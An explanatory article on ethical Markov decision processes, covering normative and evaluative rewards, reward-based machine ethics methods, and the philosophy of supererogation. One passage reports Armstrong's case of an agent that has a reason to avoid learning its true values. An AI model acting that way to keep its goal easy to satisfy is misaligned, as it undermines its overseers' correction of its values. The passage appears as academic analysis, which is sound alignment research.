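# Ethical Markov decision processes with normative and evaluative rewards

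## What is an ethical Markov decision process?

An ethical Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that has a job to do and moral rules and ideals to follow while doing it. The agent receives points, called rewards, for progress on its job, and two further rewards depend on its conduct. The normative reward subtracts points when the agent breaks an obligation or a prohibition, and the evaluative reward adds points when the agent does something praiseworthy. The computer scientists Manel Rodriguez-Soto, Maite Lopez-Sanchez and Juan Antonio Rodriguez-Aguilar developed the model in a series of papers between 2020 and 2022.

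The Barcelona group wanted to set an agent's rewards so that its best-scoring behaviour is provably ethical. Other researchers had already added ethical rewards to learning agents, but they had no proof that an agent would learn to behave ethically, so they had to train it and check how it behaved.

The work belongs to machine ethics, the attempt to build moral considerations into automated decisions. It is also presented as an answer to the value alignment problem, which is how to make artificial agents act in line with human values. *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Iason Gabriel's distinction between the ethical challenge of choosing which moral theory to put into a machine and the technical challenge of putting it there so that it reliably governs behaviour. The paper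 concentrates on the technical challenge, so any guarantee it obtains is relative to the values a designer has written down, and would hold just as well for bad ones.

### The public civility game

The group explains its model with a small grid game about litter. Two agents travel each day along a narrow path, for example from home to work, and a piece of garbage blocks the agent on the left. *Reinforcement Learning for Value Alignment*, Rodríguez Soto's doctoral thesis (2023), lists three ways for the agent to deal with it. The agent can throw the garbage out of the way at once, which is quick but may hurt the other agent. It can wait until nobody is near and then push the garbage gently aside. Or it can take the garbage to a bin, which is safe for everyone but makes the agent late.

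The moral value in the game is civility. The only norm prohibits hitting the other agent with the garbage. Leaving litter at the side of the path harms no one and doesn't break this norm, but it isn't praiseworthy.

*A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) introduced the game with two learning agents. In the later papers, only the left agent learns. The right agent follows a fixed routine. It walks forward most of the time but has a 50% chance of standing still at the start, so the left agent cannot simply memorise where the right agent will be.

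### States, actions, rewards and returns

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of step-by-step choice in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an available action. It then receives a reward and moves to a new state. Transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and action. In the civility game, a state consists of the positions of the two agents and the garbage, and the actions are the agent's moves and its ways of handling the garbage.

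The word "Markov" refers to the requirement that the state include everything about the past that makes a difference for the future, as described in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook *Reinforcement Learning*. This requirement matters for ethics because breaking a promise made ten steps ago can reduce an agent's reward only if the present state includes a record of the promise.

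What the agent learns to maximise is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much less. If the agent receives rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, its discounted return is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose γ = 0.7, and the agent loses 1 point for every step on which it has not arrived and gains 20 points on arriving. If it spends one step walking and arrives on the next, its return is −1 + 0.7 × 20 = 13. With a one-step detour, the rewards are −1, −1 and 20, and the return is −1 − 0.7 + 0.49 × 20 = 8.1. The agent still collects its 20 points, but the delay lowers its return by 4.9, more than a third of the original total. An agent with only a task reward of this kind therefore has a strong reason to leave the bin alone.

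With γ = 0, only the next reward would count. As γ approaches 1, the agent gives more weight to later rewards. Discounting also keeps the total reward finite when a task has no natural end. For example, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is about 3.33 for γ = 0.7.

A policy is a rule that determines which action the agent takes in each state, or with what probability it takes each action. Because the environment may involve chance, the same policy can produce different returns, so we judge a policy by its expected return, the average of the possible returns weighted by their probabilities. If a policy leads to the direct trip half the time and to the delayed trip the other half, its expected return is 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 8.1 = 10.55. The value of a policy in a state is its expected return from that state. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value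 in any state.

The Barcelona group finds optimal policies with Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each state and corrects it after every step. Q-learning reaches an optimal policy if it has enough practice and a suitable way of exploring. This guarantee covers tabular methods, which store a separate entry for each state and action. Rodríguez Soto confines his thesis to tabular methods because deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network, has no such guarantee.

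The ethical MDP relies on at least a version of what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, the claim that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. It starts with several separate signals but eventually combines them into one. Whether moral duties can be expressed this way is open to dispute.

### Several rewards at once

Suppose the designer cares about more than one thing and gives each its own reward. The model is then a multi-objective MDP. The states, actions and transition probabilities are the same as before, but each step now yields a list of rewards, and each policy has a list of expected discounted totals. This list is the policy's value vector. (The "value" here is a quantity of reward and has nothing to do with moral values such as civility.)

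With a single reward, any two policies that start from the same state can be compared by their total reward, and either one is higher or they tie. With several objectives, each policy has a vector of values, and these vectors often can't be ranked. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar explain in *Guaranteeing the Learning of Ethical Behaviour through Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that one policy may do better on one objective and worse on another, in which case the model alone doesn't determine which policy is better. Someone has to specify how the objectives compare.

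The simplest way to supply it is a weighted sum. The designer multiplies each entry of the vector by a positive weight and adds up the results. Rodríguez Soto gives a stripped-down version of the civility game as an illustration. The agent gets 10 points for arriving fast and 5 for arriving late. It gets an ethical reward of 1 for using the bin and −1 for throwing the garbage at the other agent. Throwing the garbage and arriving fast gives the vector (10, −1), and using the bin and arriving late gives (5, 1). Neither beats the other on both counts. If the ethical entry has weight w and the task entry has weight 1, the bin wins when

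5 + w > 10 − w,

which is to say when w is greater than 2.5. At w = 2 the agent scores 8 for throwing and 7 for the bin, so it throws. At w = 3 the scores are the other way round.

The example also shows a weakness of weighted sums. If the task rewards are ten times larger, so that arriving fast brings 100 and arriving late brings 50, the weight has to exceed 25 instead of 2.5, even though the ethics haven't changed. Peter Vamplew and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, arguing that what an agent learns under a weighted sum depends heavily on the scale of its task rewards. The Barcelona group accepts the point and calculates the weight for each environment, whereas earlier designers picked one by hand.

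Weighted sums are convenient because weighting the total of each reward and adding the results gives the same number as weighting and adding the rewards at each step, then summing over the steps. The designer can therefore replace the list of rewards with one combined reward per step, which gives an ordinary MDP that an ordinary algorithm can solve. Other ways of combining objectives generally lack this property. For example, if a reward is 1 at each of two steps, the square of the total is 4, but the squares of the two rewards add up to only 2.

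### The three rewards of the 2021 definition

In 2021 the group set out the model in the form that gives it its name. Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, define an ethical multi-objective MDP as a multi-objective MDP

⟨S, A, (R_0, R_N, R_E), T⟩

where S is the set of states, A gives the actions available in each state and T holds the transition probabilities. The three rewards are:

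- R_0, the individual reward, for the agent's own task without any ethical considerations. In the civility game it makes the agent hurry to its destination.
- R_N, the normative reward, which is never positive. It penalises violations of norms, such as hitting the other agent with the garbage, and is zero otherwise.
- R_E, the evaluative reward, which is never negative. It rewards praiseworthy actions, such as putting the garbage in the bin, and is zero otherwise.

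Each policy then has a value vector (V_0, V_N, V_E), with one expected discounted total for each reward.

An agent earns nothing for obeying a norm, because obedience is the least one expects of anybody, so the highest normative reward it can get is zero. It also isn't penalised for passing up a chance to do something praiseworthy. An agent that waits and then pushes the garbage harmlessly aside gets zero on both ethical rewards, because its conduct is permissible but unremarkable.

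Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use two ethical rewards to prevent an agent from accumulating praiseworthy actions while disregarding some of its norms. If an agent throws garbage at someone once and uses the bin twice, with a penalty of 1 for the throw, a reward of 1 for each use of the bin and no discounting, a single ethical reward would total 1. Keeping separate totals of −1 and 2 makes the offence visible. The definition alone does not settle whether the offence still counts for as much once a weighted sum has merged the rewards again.

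The group has not always written the reward vector in the same way. In the May 2021 workshop paper, and again in 2022, the vector has two entries, (R_0, R_N + R_E), the second of which adds norms and praise together. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) restates the definition in this two-entry form. The change makes little difference to the final result, because the 2021 method with three entries gives R_N and R_E the same weight, called the ethical weight.

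### From ethical knowledge to a single reward

Building an agent that acts on a moral value takes two steps. In the first, reward specification, the designer starts from the agent's task and a moral value such as civility, and turns ethical knowledge into reward functions. The result is an ethical multi-objective MDP. The second step, ethical embedding, merges the individual and ethical rewards into one. The agent can then learn in the resulting ordinary MDP, which the group calls an ethical environment. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) still summarises the approach as the same two steps.

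In 2020 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues added the normative and evaluative rewards to the task reward, without a separate step for finding a weight. The 2021 conference paper starts from a given reward specification and covers the embedding. In 2022 Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues covered both specification and embedding.

Rodríguez Soto argues against skipping the embedding and giving the agent its rewards separately for a more sophisticated algorithm to balance. Separate rewards make the learning problem harder. They also require the agent's algorithm to give the ethical rewards proper weight, which a designer cannot count on when somebody else has built the agent. If the ethical rewards are already part of a single reward, any algorithm that maximises reward will take them into account. The drawback is that the approach then depends entirely on the merged reward being right.

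Each step of the approach raises different doubts. For reward specification, the questions are why praise needs its own reward, how a norm becomes a number, and whether a penalty can capture what a duty is. For embedding, they are how large the ethical weight must be, what happens when the most praised course of action breaks a norm, and how to proceed when several moral values compete. The definition of an ethical policy comes between these two steps and sets what the embedding must achieve. Whether praiseworthy acts remain optional for the agent depends on that definition.

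The name "ethical MDP" has two other uses in this literature, which can confuse readers. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2022) mainly use it for the ordinary MDP that the embedding produces, which has a single merged reward. They call the model with separate rewards an ethical multi-objective MDP. *Ethical Markov Decision Processes with Moral Worth as Rewards* (Stojanovski, Bourdache and colleagues, 2024) uses the name for its own formalism, whose reward has four parts that count good caused, harm caused, good repaired and harm repaired.

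## How did machine ethics come to be treated as reward design?

For years, most researchers in machine ethics tried to write morality down as rules. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) write that logic-based methods dominated the field and that researchers drew on moral theories such as utilitarianism and Kantian ethics. A 2015 robot architecture by Briggs and Scheutz checked each instruction against a list of conditions, including whether carrying it out would violate a normative principle, and could refuse on that ground. MedEthEx, a 2006 program for medical decisions, started with a list of duties and inferred from solved cases which duties outweighed others.

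Abel, MacGlashan and Littman (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning As a Framework for Ethical Decision Making*, objected that somebody has to supply the rules or duties in advance. The robot cannot reason about a condition that nobody encoded, and MedEthEx still needs its list of duties. Neither can weigh up what to do when it is unsure what is right. Abel and colleagues proposed making ethics the quantity that a reinforcement learner tries to maximise. Over the next four years, other groups also built ethical rewards, but they took the ethical signal from very different sources and combined it with the agent's task in different ways.

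### An ethical utility function the agent cannot see

Abel and colleagues assume that a single "true" ethical utility function scores everything the agent might do, and that the agent doesn't know which function it is. They model this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see the whole state. The agent receives observations that depend on the state and uses them to update its beliefs, which are the probabilities it gives to the possible states. The ethical utility function is part of the hidden state, so the agent learns what is right as it would learn any other hidden fact, from its observations.

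The POMDP formulation addresses a problem that Armstrong described in 2015. His agent maximised a mixture of candidate utility functions, each weighted by its probability of being the true one. New information changes the weights, so the agent may expect that learning something will lead it to make choices that score poorly under its current mixture, which gives it a reason to avoid learning. In the POMDP, the objective stays fixed and only the agent's beliefs change, so it cannot make its goal easier by staying ignorant.

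The main example, Cake or Death, also comes from Armstrong. The agent initially considers it equally likely that baking people cakes is ethical or that killing people is. It can bake a cake for one person, kill three people, or ask a companion, without penalty, which is ethical. The companion always knows the answer. Baking gives a reward of 1 if baking is ethical, killing gives a reward of 3 if killing is ethical, and the wrong choice gives no reward.

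| Policy | Return if baking is ethical | Return if killing is ethical | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bake at once | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Kill at once | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Ask, then do what is ethical | 1 | 3 | 2 |

Asking comes out best, which Abel and colleagues regard as the sensible result, and killing at once comes second. If nobody were around to ask, the agent would kill even if it were 70% sure that baking was right, because baking would have an expected value of 0.7 and killing 0.9. The example has no penalty for killing people wrongly, so it scores a mistaken killing the same as mistakenly baking a cake.

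Knoks and Slavkovik accept that a true ethical utility function gives us a standard for judging the agent, but they argue that the agent's policy is moral only incidentally. The policy is sensible because it maximises expected reward, which they think has little to do with whether it is morally right. They also find the example's moral theory very odd, since it makes killing three people the best action in one of the two states.

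I think the charge of incidental morality is more convincing once we change a number in Cake or Death that has nothing to do with ethics. Without that change, the charge looks unfair, because the only reward is the ethical one and asking first earns the highest possible score in either state.

Abel and colleagues leave discounting out of this calculation. Asking takes a step, so with a discount factor γ the third policy is worth 2γ, which is less than the value of killing at once whenever γ is below 0.75. At γ = 0.7, the value used in the civility game, the agent gets 1.4 for asking and 1.5 for killing without asking, even though its ethical utility function and beliefs haven't changed.

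The other example, Burning Room, combines a task and ethics in one reward function. A person sends a robot to fetch an object from a room that may be on fire. The short route may destroy the robot if there is a fire, and the long route leaves a 5% chance that the object burns. The robot doesn't know whether the person cares more about the object or the robot, but it can ask. The reward is 10 for fetching the object by the short route, 6 for fetching it by the long route, and −0.5 for asking. Losing the object gives −10, and losing the robot gives −5 or −20, depending on what the person values.

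Abel and colleagues conclude that the robot should ask first if there is a fire, but their figures support this only if the robot already thinks it more than 62.5% likely that the person prefers the object. They value taking the long way in a fire at 5.7, whatever the person prefers. Even without discounting, asking first is worth 5.2 if the person prefers the robot and 6.0 if the person prefers the object. At even odds that averages 5.6, so the robot does slightly better to take the long way without asking.

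Abel and colleagues see an advantage in an agent that asks only when the answer is worth what it takes to get it. That agent would not perform horrible medical experiments on people to find out whether such experiments are unethical. Abel and colleagues also acknowledge that solving POMDPs exactly is intractable even over a limited number of steps, and that somebody still has to model the candidate utility functions and how observations bear on them. For this modeling, they point to methods that learn from demonstrations, feedback or language.

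### Rewards drawn from stories and behaviour

In *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016), Riedl and Harrison argue that machines should learn values from stories, because programmers cannot list everything a machine ought not to do and stories contain the values that a culture holds tacitly. An agent rewarded only for getting hold of a drug might rob the pharmacy, but most stories people tell about a trip to the pharmacy don't involve robbing it. The paper appeared in the same AAAI workshop collection, *AI, Ethics, and Society*, as the one by Abel and colleagues.

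Their system, Quixote, takes in many stories about the same task, filters out the noise, and builds a tree of the sequences of events the stories support. A news release from Georgia Tech, where the two worked, compares the tree to a Choose-Your-Own-Adventure novel in which the agent makes plot choices and is rewarded or punished for them. The agent learns from these rewards and punishments by ordinary reinforcement learning, so it can still depart from the stories in extreme circumstances. Because the stories cover both the task and the usual way of doing it, a reward drawn from them covers both.

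In *Learning From Stories*, Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested Quixote in Robbery World, a simulated bank robbery, using stories from workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. This setting shows a limit of the method. The reward follows what usually happens in stories of a given kind, so a reward learned from robbery stories can favor robbing the bank. Riedl called the technique a primitive first step toward general moral reasoning, best for robots with a limited purpose that have to deal with people.

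In *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wu and Lin (2017) propose that agents learn ethical behavior from records of what people do. They argue that the designer of a shopping robot should be able to concentrate on shopping without having to think about lost children and wet floors. Writing a reward for every such case takes a lot of work, and the right response may change with the situation. Wu and Lin assume that people mostly behave ethically whatever they are doing, so the robot can learn from data on people jogging or wandering about, even if nobody in the data is shopping.

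Their method, ethics shaping, adds an extra reward H to the task reward at each step. It compares how likely the agent is to choose an action with how likely people are to choose it in the same state:

- If the agent is more likely than people to choose the action, and people almost never choose it, H is a penalty of c_n × D.
- If the agent is less likely than people to choose the action, and people very often choose it, H is a bonus of c_p × D.
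- Otherwise H is zero.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero when they are the same. The designer picks the multipliers c_n and c_p. Suppose there are two actions, and people choose the harmful one 5% of the time. If the agent chooses it 50% of the time, D is about 0.83. When the agent has learned to choose it only 10% of the time, D is about 0.02 and the penalty has nearly disappeared. The ethical reward therefore changes as the agent learns, whereas the reward function of an ordinary MDP stays fixed.

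Wu and Lin tested ethics shaping in a game called Grab a Milk. A robot crosses a 10 × 10 grid to fetch milk, losing 1 point per step and gaining 20 at the end. The grid also holds 16 babies, five of them crying. The robot comforts a crying baby by moving onto its square, but hurts a quiet baby by doing the same. The task reward doesn't depend on the babies, and 48,620 routes reach the milk in the minimum of 18 steps. With ethics shaping, the robot learned to hurt fewer babies and comfort more of them, with little effect on how fast it learned the task. It comforted more babies than the "humans" in the data, because it learned to plan several steps ahead, while the data came from a random walk.

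Wu and Lin simulated the "human" behaviour with a random walk that avoided quiet babies and comforted adjacent crying ones with 95% probability. The experiment shows that a learner can recover two clean rules from noisy examples, but not whether real human data contain the rules we would want.

I see a further difficulty in the penalty itself, which depends on how rare an action is.

 

An unusually generous act is also rare. If almost nobody picks up a stranger's litter, an agent that does meets the condition for a penalty, because it is doing something people almost never do. The bonus goes to what nearly everybody does, which is closer to common decency than to going beyond the call of duty.

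*Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours* (2023) acknowledges that Wu and Lin's ethical signal is mostly independent of the task, but points out two practical problems with their approach. If a society's norms change, somebody will probably have to collect new data and retrain the agents from scratch. And a regulator who wants to know how the agents should behave has to study a large, awkward dataset, which is harder to read than a list of norms.

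In 2017, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz had already warned about learning ethics through inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour. According to Wu and Lin, they objected that the learner may pick up unethical biases from its data and cannot infer temporally complex norms, which depend on the order or history of events. A duty to return what one has borrowed is one such norm. If the learned reward depends only on the present state and action, and the state contains no record of the loan, the reward cannot penalise a failure to return the item, however much data the learner has.

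Wu and Lin reply that their method avoids both faults. They say that data from people with many different goals should contain less bias, and that a queue of recent behaviour for each state lets old norms drop out as people abandon them. The queue helps when norms change over the years, but not with the borrowed item, because the robot's state in Grab a Milk is only its position on the grid. Varied goals also don't remove a bias that most of the population shares.

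### Separate policies for the task and the constraint

Two papers from 2019 described agents that learned restrictions from examples, while the task had its own separate reward. Balakrishnan and colleagues used this approach so that nobody had to write out the behavioural constraints. *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, by Noothigattu and colleagues, used the video game Pac-Man, in which the player eats dots in a maze while ghosts chase him. He can also eat ghosts for extra points when they become "scared", and a rule against doing so stood in for ethics.

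In the set-up Knoks and Slavkovik describe, one policy learns from the game's own rewards: 10 points for a dot, 500 for eating all the dots, 200 for eating a scared ghost, and −500 for running into a ghost that isn't scared. For the second policy, inverse reinforcement learning extracts a reward from demonstrations of the desired behaviour, and the agent learns a constrained policy from that reward. An algorithm called the orchestrator selects which of the two policies to use at each moment. The ethical signal is never added to the task reward, and it affects the agent only when the orchestrator selects the constrained policy.

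The reward learned from the demonstrations was about 0.003 for eating a dot, 0.55 for eating all the dots and −0.97 for eating a ghost. A fourth weight, −0.23, is presumably for running into a ghost that isn't scared. Noothigattu and colleagues took the −0.97 as clear evidence that the agent had learned the rule, since the game awards 200 points for eating a ghost. They showed that Pac-Man can do well without eating any ghosts. They could make Pac-Man either leave the ghosts alone or collect more points by changing the orchestrator setting that controls the trade-off.

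Knoks and Slavkovik object that the learned reward blends moral terms with task terms. The 0.55 for eating all the dots is about winning. It appears because the demonstrator was playing the game as well as sparing ghosts, and inverse reinforcement learning fits a single reward to all of the player's behavior. Knoks and Slavkovik conclude that there is no principled basis for calling the constrained policy moral, because there is no separate moral reward to judge it by.

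This matters to anyone who wants to prove that an agent behaves as ethically as its environment allows, even though Pac-Man does leave the ghosts alone. That proof requires an ethical score that we can compute separately from the task. In a maze with one rule, we can count the eaten ghosts. With many rules of different importance, someone has to say how much each counts, and we can't work that out from the blended reward.

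### How much the ethical reward should count

Noothigattu and colleagues had to choose a setting for the orchestrator. Wu and Lin had to choose the multipliers c_n and c_p, which they tuned along with the learning rate and the discount factor, reporting the best performance they found. A designer who adds an ethical reward to a task reward must also choose how large to make it. The right size depends on the scale of the task rewards, a problem Vamplew and colleagues warned about in 2018. In Grab a Milk, for example, a fixed penalty of 5 points would make the robot take two extra steps to avoid a quiet baby if each step loses the robot 1 point, but not if each step loses it 10.

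### Norms and praise as rewards in a game of several agents

In their 2020 paper on sequential moral dilemmas, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues returned to norms written by people, but turned them into rewards for learning agents. A designer represents a moral value by a set of norms, each with a penalty for breaking it, and an evaluation function that scores how praiseworthy actions are. The group calls this pair the value's "signature" to make clear that it doesn't capture everything about a value such as civility.

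The setting is a Markov game, which extends an MDP to several agents. Each agent has its own rewards, and the outcome depends on what all of them do. The solution concept is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of policies in which no agent can do better by changing only its own policy. A sequential moral dilemma is a Markov game in which the agents can behave ethically but at least one equilibrium is unethical, so agents that follow their own interests may settle into unethical behaviour.

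In the civility game, the group calculated what each agent can expect from an ethical policy (taking the garbage to the bin) and from an unethical one (pushing it away as fast as possible), before adding any ethical rewards:

| | Other agent is ethical | Other agent is unethical |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is ethical | 5.30 | 4.37 |
| Agent is unethical | 6.38 | 5.45 |

Whatever the other agent does, an agent gains 1.08 by being unethical, so both end up being unethical and get 5.45 each. If both were ethical, they would get slightly less, 5.30 each. This differs from an ordinary social dilemma such as the tragedy of the commons, where everybody would be better off if everybody held back. Under their own rewards, the agents have no mutual advantage to gain by agreeing to be civil, so the reason to be civil has to come from outside the task.

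The group changes the rewards until every equilibrium is ethical. They give a sufficient condition: for each agent, the best return it can get by behaving ethically, when the others act in the way that is worst for it, must exceed the highest return it could get by behaving unethically. In the table, the ethical return is 4.37 and the unethical return is 6.38, so the ethical rewards have to make up a shortfall of 2.01. The group set both the penalty for hitting the other agent and the reward for using the bin at 10.

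They then trained two Q-learning agents, repeating the experiment 300 times for each of three sets of rewards. With the task reward alone, somebody got hurt in 63% of episodes and the garbage reached a bin in 13%. With only the penalty added, nobody got hurt, and the garbage landed in the bin 45% of the time and at the side of the path another 45%. With the reward for using the bin as well, all the garbage went into the bin and still nobody got hurt. The average trip took 3.68 steps with the task reward alone, 4.05 with the penalty and 4.08 with both ethical rewards. The penalty, which stopped the agents from throwing garbage at people, therefore accounted for nearly all the delay.

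The two values of 10 were hand-picked, and the group points out that infinitely many others would satisfy the condition. A designer can use the condition to check a guess, but the check takes a lot of computation in larger games, and a failed check doesn't supply a better guess. The 2021 papers replaced the guess with a calculation of the ethical weight, which a designer can repeat after rescaling the task.

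The 2020 theorem also concerns equilibria, and it doesn't guarantee that two agents learning at the same time will reach one, although they did in experiments with the civility game. The later papers have only one learner, which faces an ordinary MDP, so the convergence guarantee for Q-learning applies. In 2022 the group combined reward specification and the embedding into a single procedure that led from a written moral value to a policy the agent would provably learn.

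## Why separate what is required from what is praiseworthy?

In the civility game, a penalty for hitting the other agent kept everybody safe but left much of the garbage at the side of the path. Penalising littering too could have got all the garbage into the bin, but it would have treated using the bin as a duty. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues wanted to treat using the bin as good but not required, so they rewarded it instead.

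### Three categories and the assumption behind them

Moral philosophers have traditionally sorted acts into those that are obligatory, those that are prohibited, and those that are permitted but not required. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues write that virtue ethics, consequentialism and duty ethics all developed when people took this scheme for granted. They say the scheme assumes that an act is obligatory because it is good, prohibited because it is bad, and permitted because it is neither. Under that assumption, knowing whether an act is good is enough to tell whether it is obligatory.

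Under this assumption, using the bin can't be both good and optional. If using the bin is good, the agent must use it, and an agent that pushes the garbage harmlessly aside does wrong. If the agent may push the garbage aside, then using the bin is morally neutral, like walking on the left of the path rather than the right.

The history is less uniform than the 2022 paper suggests. The philosopher David Heyd, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), describes a long Roman Catholic tradition that distinguished precepts, which bind everyone, from counsels, which are for people who aim at perfection. In Matthew's Gospel, Jesus tells a man to keep the commandments if he wants eternal life, and to sell what he has and give to the poor if he wants to be perfect. The word "supererogation" comes from the Latin for paying out more than is due. Luther and Calvin attacked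 the doctrine, arguing that not even a saint can do everything duty demands, let alone exceed it. Interest in the idea then declined, and Heyd dates its revival in secular ethics to 1958.

### Saints and heroes

J. O. Urmson published "Saints and Heroes" in 1958. Pybus's *'Saints and Heroes'* (1982) summarises Urmson's cases before arguing against him. A soldier throws himself on a live grenade to save the others, and a doctor volunteers to treat people in a plague-stricken city. For Urmson, the soldier is a hero because he goes beyond his duty, either despite natural fear or without having to struggle with it. The doctor is a saint because he goes far beyond his duty, either despite his own interests and inclinations or without effort.

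Neither act fits the threefold scheme. The soldier may have felt bound to do it, but we couldn't tell his surviving comrades that they should have jumped, and we couldn't reproach other doctors for staying at home. So the acts aren't duties, and they clearly aren't wrong. Calling them "permitted" is true but leaves out why they matter, since taking a different road home is also permitted and deserves no moral praise. Urmson concluded that we need a fourth category. He thought of duty as the minimum that people require of each other to live together and can demand like a debt. The fourth category sits above duty and contains acts that people perform out of a positive ideal.

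Chopra's early reply, *Professor Urmson on 'saints and Heroes'*, calls the old scheme defensible and suggests that Urmson's presentation made it look worse than it is. It also notes that saintly and heroic acts are only the most conspicuous members of Urmson's new class. The International Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Supererogation* (2013) adds minor favours and, sometimes, forgiveness, and compares them with extra credit at school and medals in the army. The formalism needs this wider class because carrying garbage to a bin is much closer to a minor favour than to jumping on a grenade.

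Elizabeth Pybus denies that any acts go beyond duty. She argues that if we call someone a hero and mean it as moral praise, we are saying that people ought to be like that. We must then accept that we ought to live up to the ideal ourselves, because an ideal that nobody has any obligation to pursue isn't a moral one. She acknowledges that this seems to require everybody to jump on grenades, which would be absurd and pointless. She therefore attaches the obligation to character. We praise the soldier who jumps on a grenade for his courage, and all of us have a duty to be as brave as we can. An agoraphobe who does an elderly neighbour's shopping may be just as brave as the soldier.

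Moral judgments should bear on what we do, as Pybus says. But an ideal can give us a reason to act without obliging us to, and her argument doesn't rule this out. Her solution also doesn't help the designer of an ethical MDP, who scores acts but not character. If praise implied obligation in that model, the agent would be obliged to perform every praiseworthy act. The underlying puzzle is how an act can be morally best and still optional, which philosophers call the paradox of supererogation.

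### Good acts nobody owes, and bad acts nobody forbids

In "Supererogation and Offence" (1963), Roderick Chisholm generalized Urmson's point by considering both the value of doing something and the value of not doing it. Heyd lists the resulting categories, and the table adds examples.

| Doing it | Not doing it | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Bad | Obligatory | Paying back a debt |
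| Not good | Not bad | Permitted | Walking on the left of a path |
| Bad | Good | Prohibited | Theft |
| Good | Not bad | Supererogatory | Volunteering in a plague city |
| Bad | Not good | Offence | Lingering at a restaurant table while others wait |

In the old scheme, if it is good to do something, it is bad not to do it. Judging the omission separately allows for Urmson's fourth category, acts that are good but not required, and also for acts that are bad but not forbidden. Chisholm called these bad but permitted acts offences, and other philosophers call them suberogatory.

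Heyd doubts that offences matter much. The convincing examples are trivial, like the restaurant table case, where the behaviour is inconsiderate rather than immoral. Ingratitude is more serious, but it has traditionally counted as a grave sin, not as something permissible. Nobody has found a villainous act that is permissible in the way that a heroic act is optional. Heyd thinks this asymmetry is to be expected, because morality cannot demand extreme goodness, but extreme badness is the first thing it prohibits. Paul McNamara, whose 2011 analysis Heyd also reports, still finds important analogies between the two sides if we look at acts that are permissible but less than the best, and leave aside whether the agent is to blame.

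A game about litter contains trivial offences. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues list only four categories of act and leave out the offence, but their definition of a moral value allows for it. Their evaluation function scores each act from −1 to 1. Prohibited acts must score below zero and obligatory acts must score zero or more, but a permitted act may have any score. A designer can therefore classify leaving litter at the side of the path as permitted and give it a negative score because it is somewhat uncivil.

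The agent never learns this, because the evaluative reward replaces every negative score with zero. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues say they do this to avoid restricting the agent's choices any further. Suppose there were no bin, and the agent could either drop the garbage where people have to step around it or carry it two steps further to the verge. If the only norm prohibits hitting people, both options get zero on both ethical rewards, so the agent drops the garbage in people's way because it is in a hurry. A designer who wants to prevent this has to prohibit it, which turns the offence back into a violation.

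### Duty as a minimum

The formalism's view of how duties relate to ideals comes from Heyd. He describes morality as having a deontic side, which concerns duties, obligations and rights, and an axiological (roughly, evaluative) side, which concerns goodness, ideals and virtues. Duties are fairly definite, so someone who owes 50 euros has fulfilled the duty once they pay it. Ideals have no such end point, since a generous person could always have given more.

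Duties apply to everyone, so they can include only what everyone is able to do. They secure the minimum that a just society needs. Ideals go beyond that minimum, and we can commend and recommend them but not strictly require them. The two ethical rewards differ in a similar way, since the normative total cannot rise above zero, while the evaluative total increases with every further praiseworthy act.

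According to Heyd, a supererogatory act gets part of its value from the good the agent intends and part from being optional. Making it compulsory would therefore remove some of that value.

He also shows that such acts are hard to define by praise. "Good to do, but not bad not to do" is too weak, because leaving a supererogatory act undone can have terrible results, as when nobody jumps on the grenade and several people die. "Praiseworthy to do, but not blameworthy not to do" is closer, but we often praise people for doing their duty when it frightens them, and we often don't praise a favour that took no effort. Praise also tends to be about the person, whereas supererogation is mainly about the act.

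Some definitions, including Heyd's, also require the agent to have altruistic intentions. Heyd therefore doubts that governments, as impersonal institutions, can act supererogatorily. A Q-learning agent that uses the bin because this raises its return would not meet the requirement. The evaluative reward can get an agent to act as a considerate person would, which is all the designers need, but it doesn't give the agent that person's motives.

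### How right and wrong differ from good and bad

Heyd's two sides could still turn out to be one. Perhaps "required" just means "very good", in which case a single scale would be enough. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, gives five reasons to think that they are separate families of concepts:

- Required and permitted are two ways of describing the same boundary, a relation that logicians call duality. You are required to return a book exactly when you are not permitted to keep it. Goodness has no partner of this kind. It can be good to spend the evening with a friend and also good not to.
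- Forbidden simply means not permitted, but bad does not mean not good. A dull afternoon isn't good, and that doesn't make it bad.
- Goodness comes in grades. One gift can be better than another, or the best of all. Repaying one debt is never "more required" than repaying another.
- Between good and bad there is a neutral middle. Nothing lies between required and forbidden in the same way. If either of two antidotes would save someone's life, giving the first is neither required nor forbidden, but nobody would describe it as halfway between the two.
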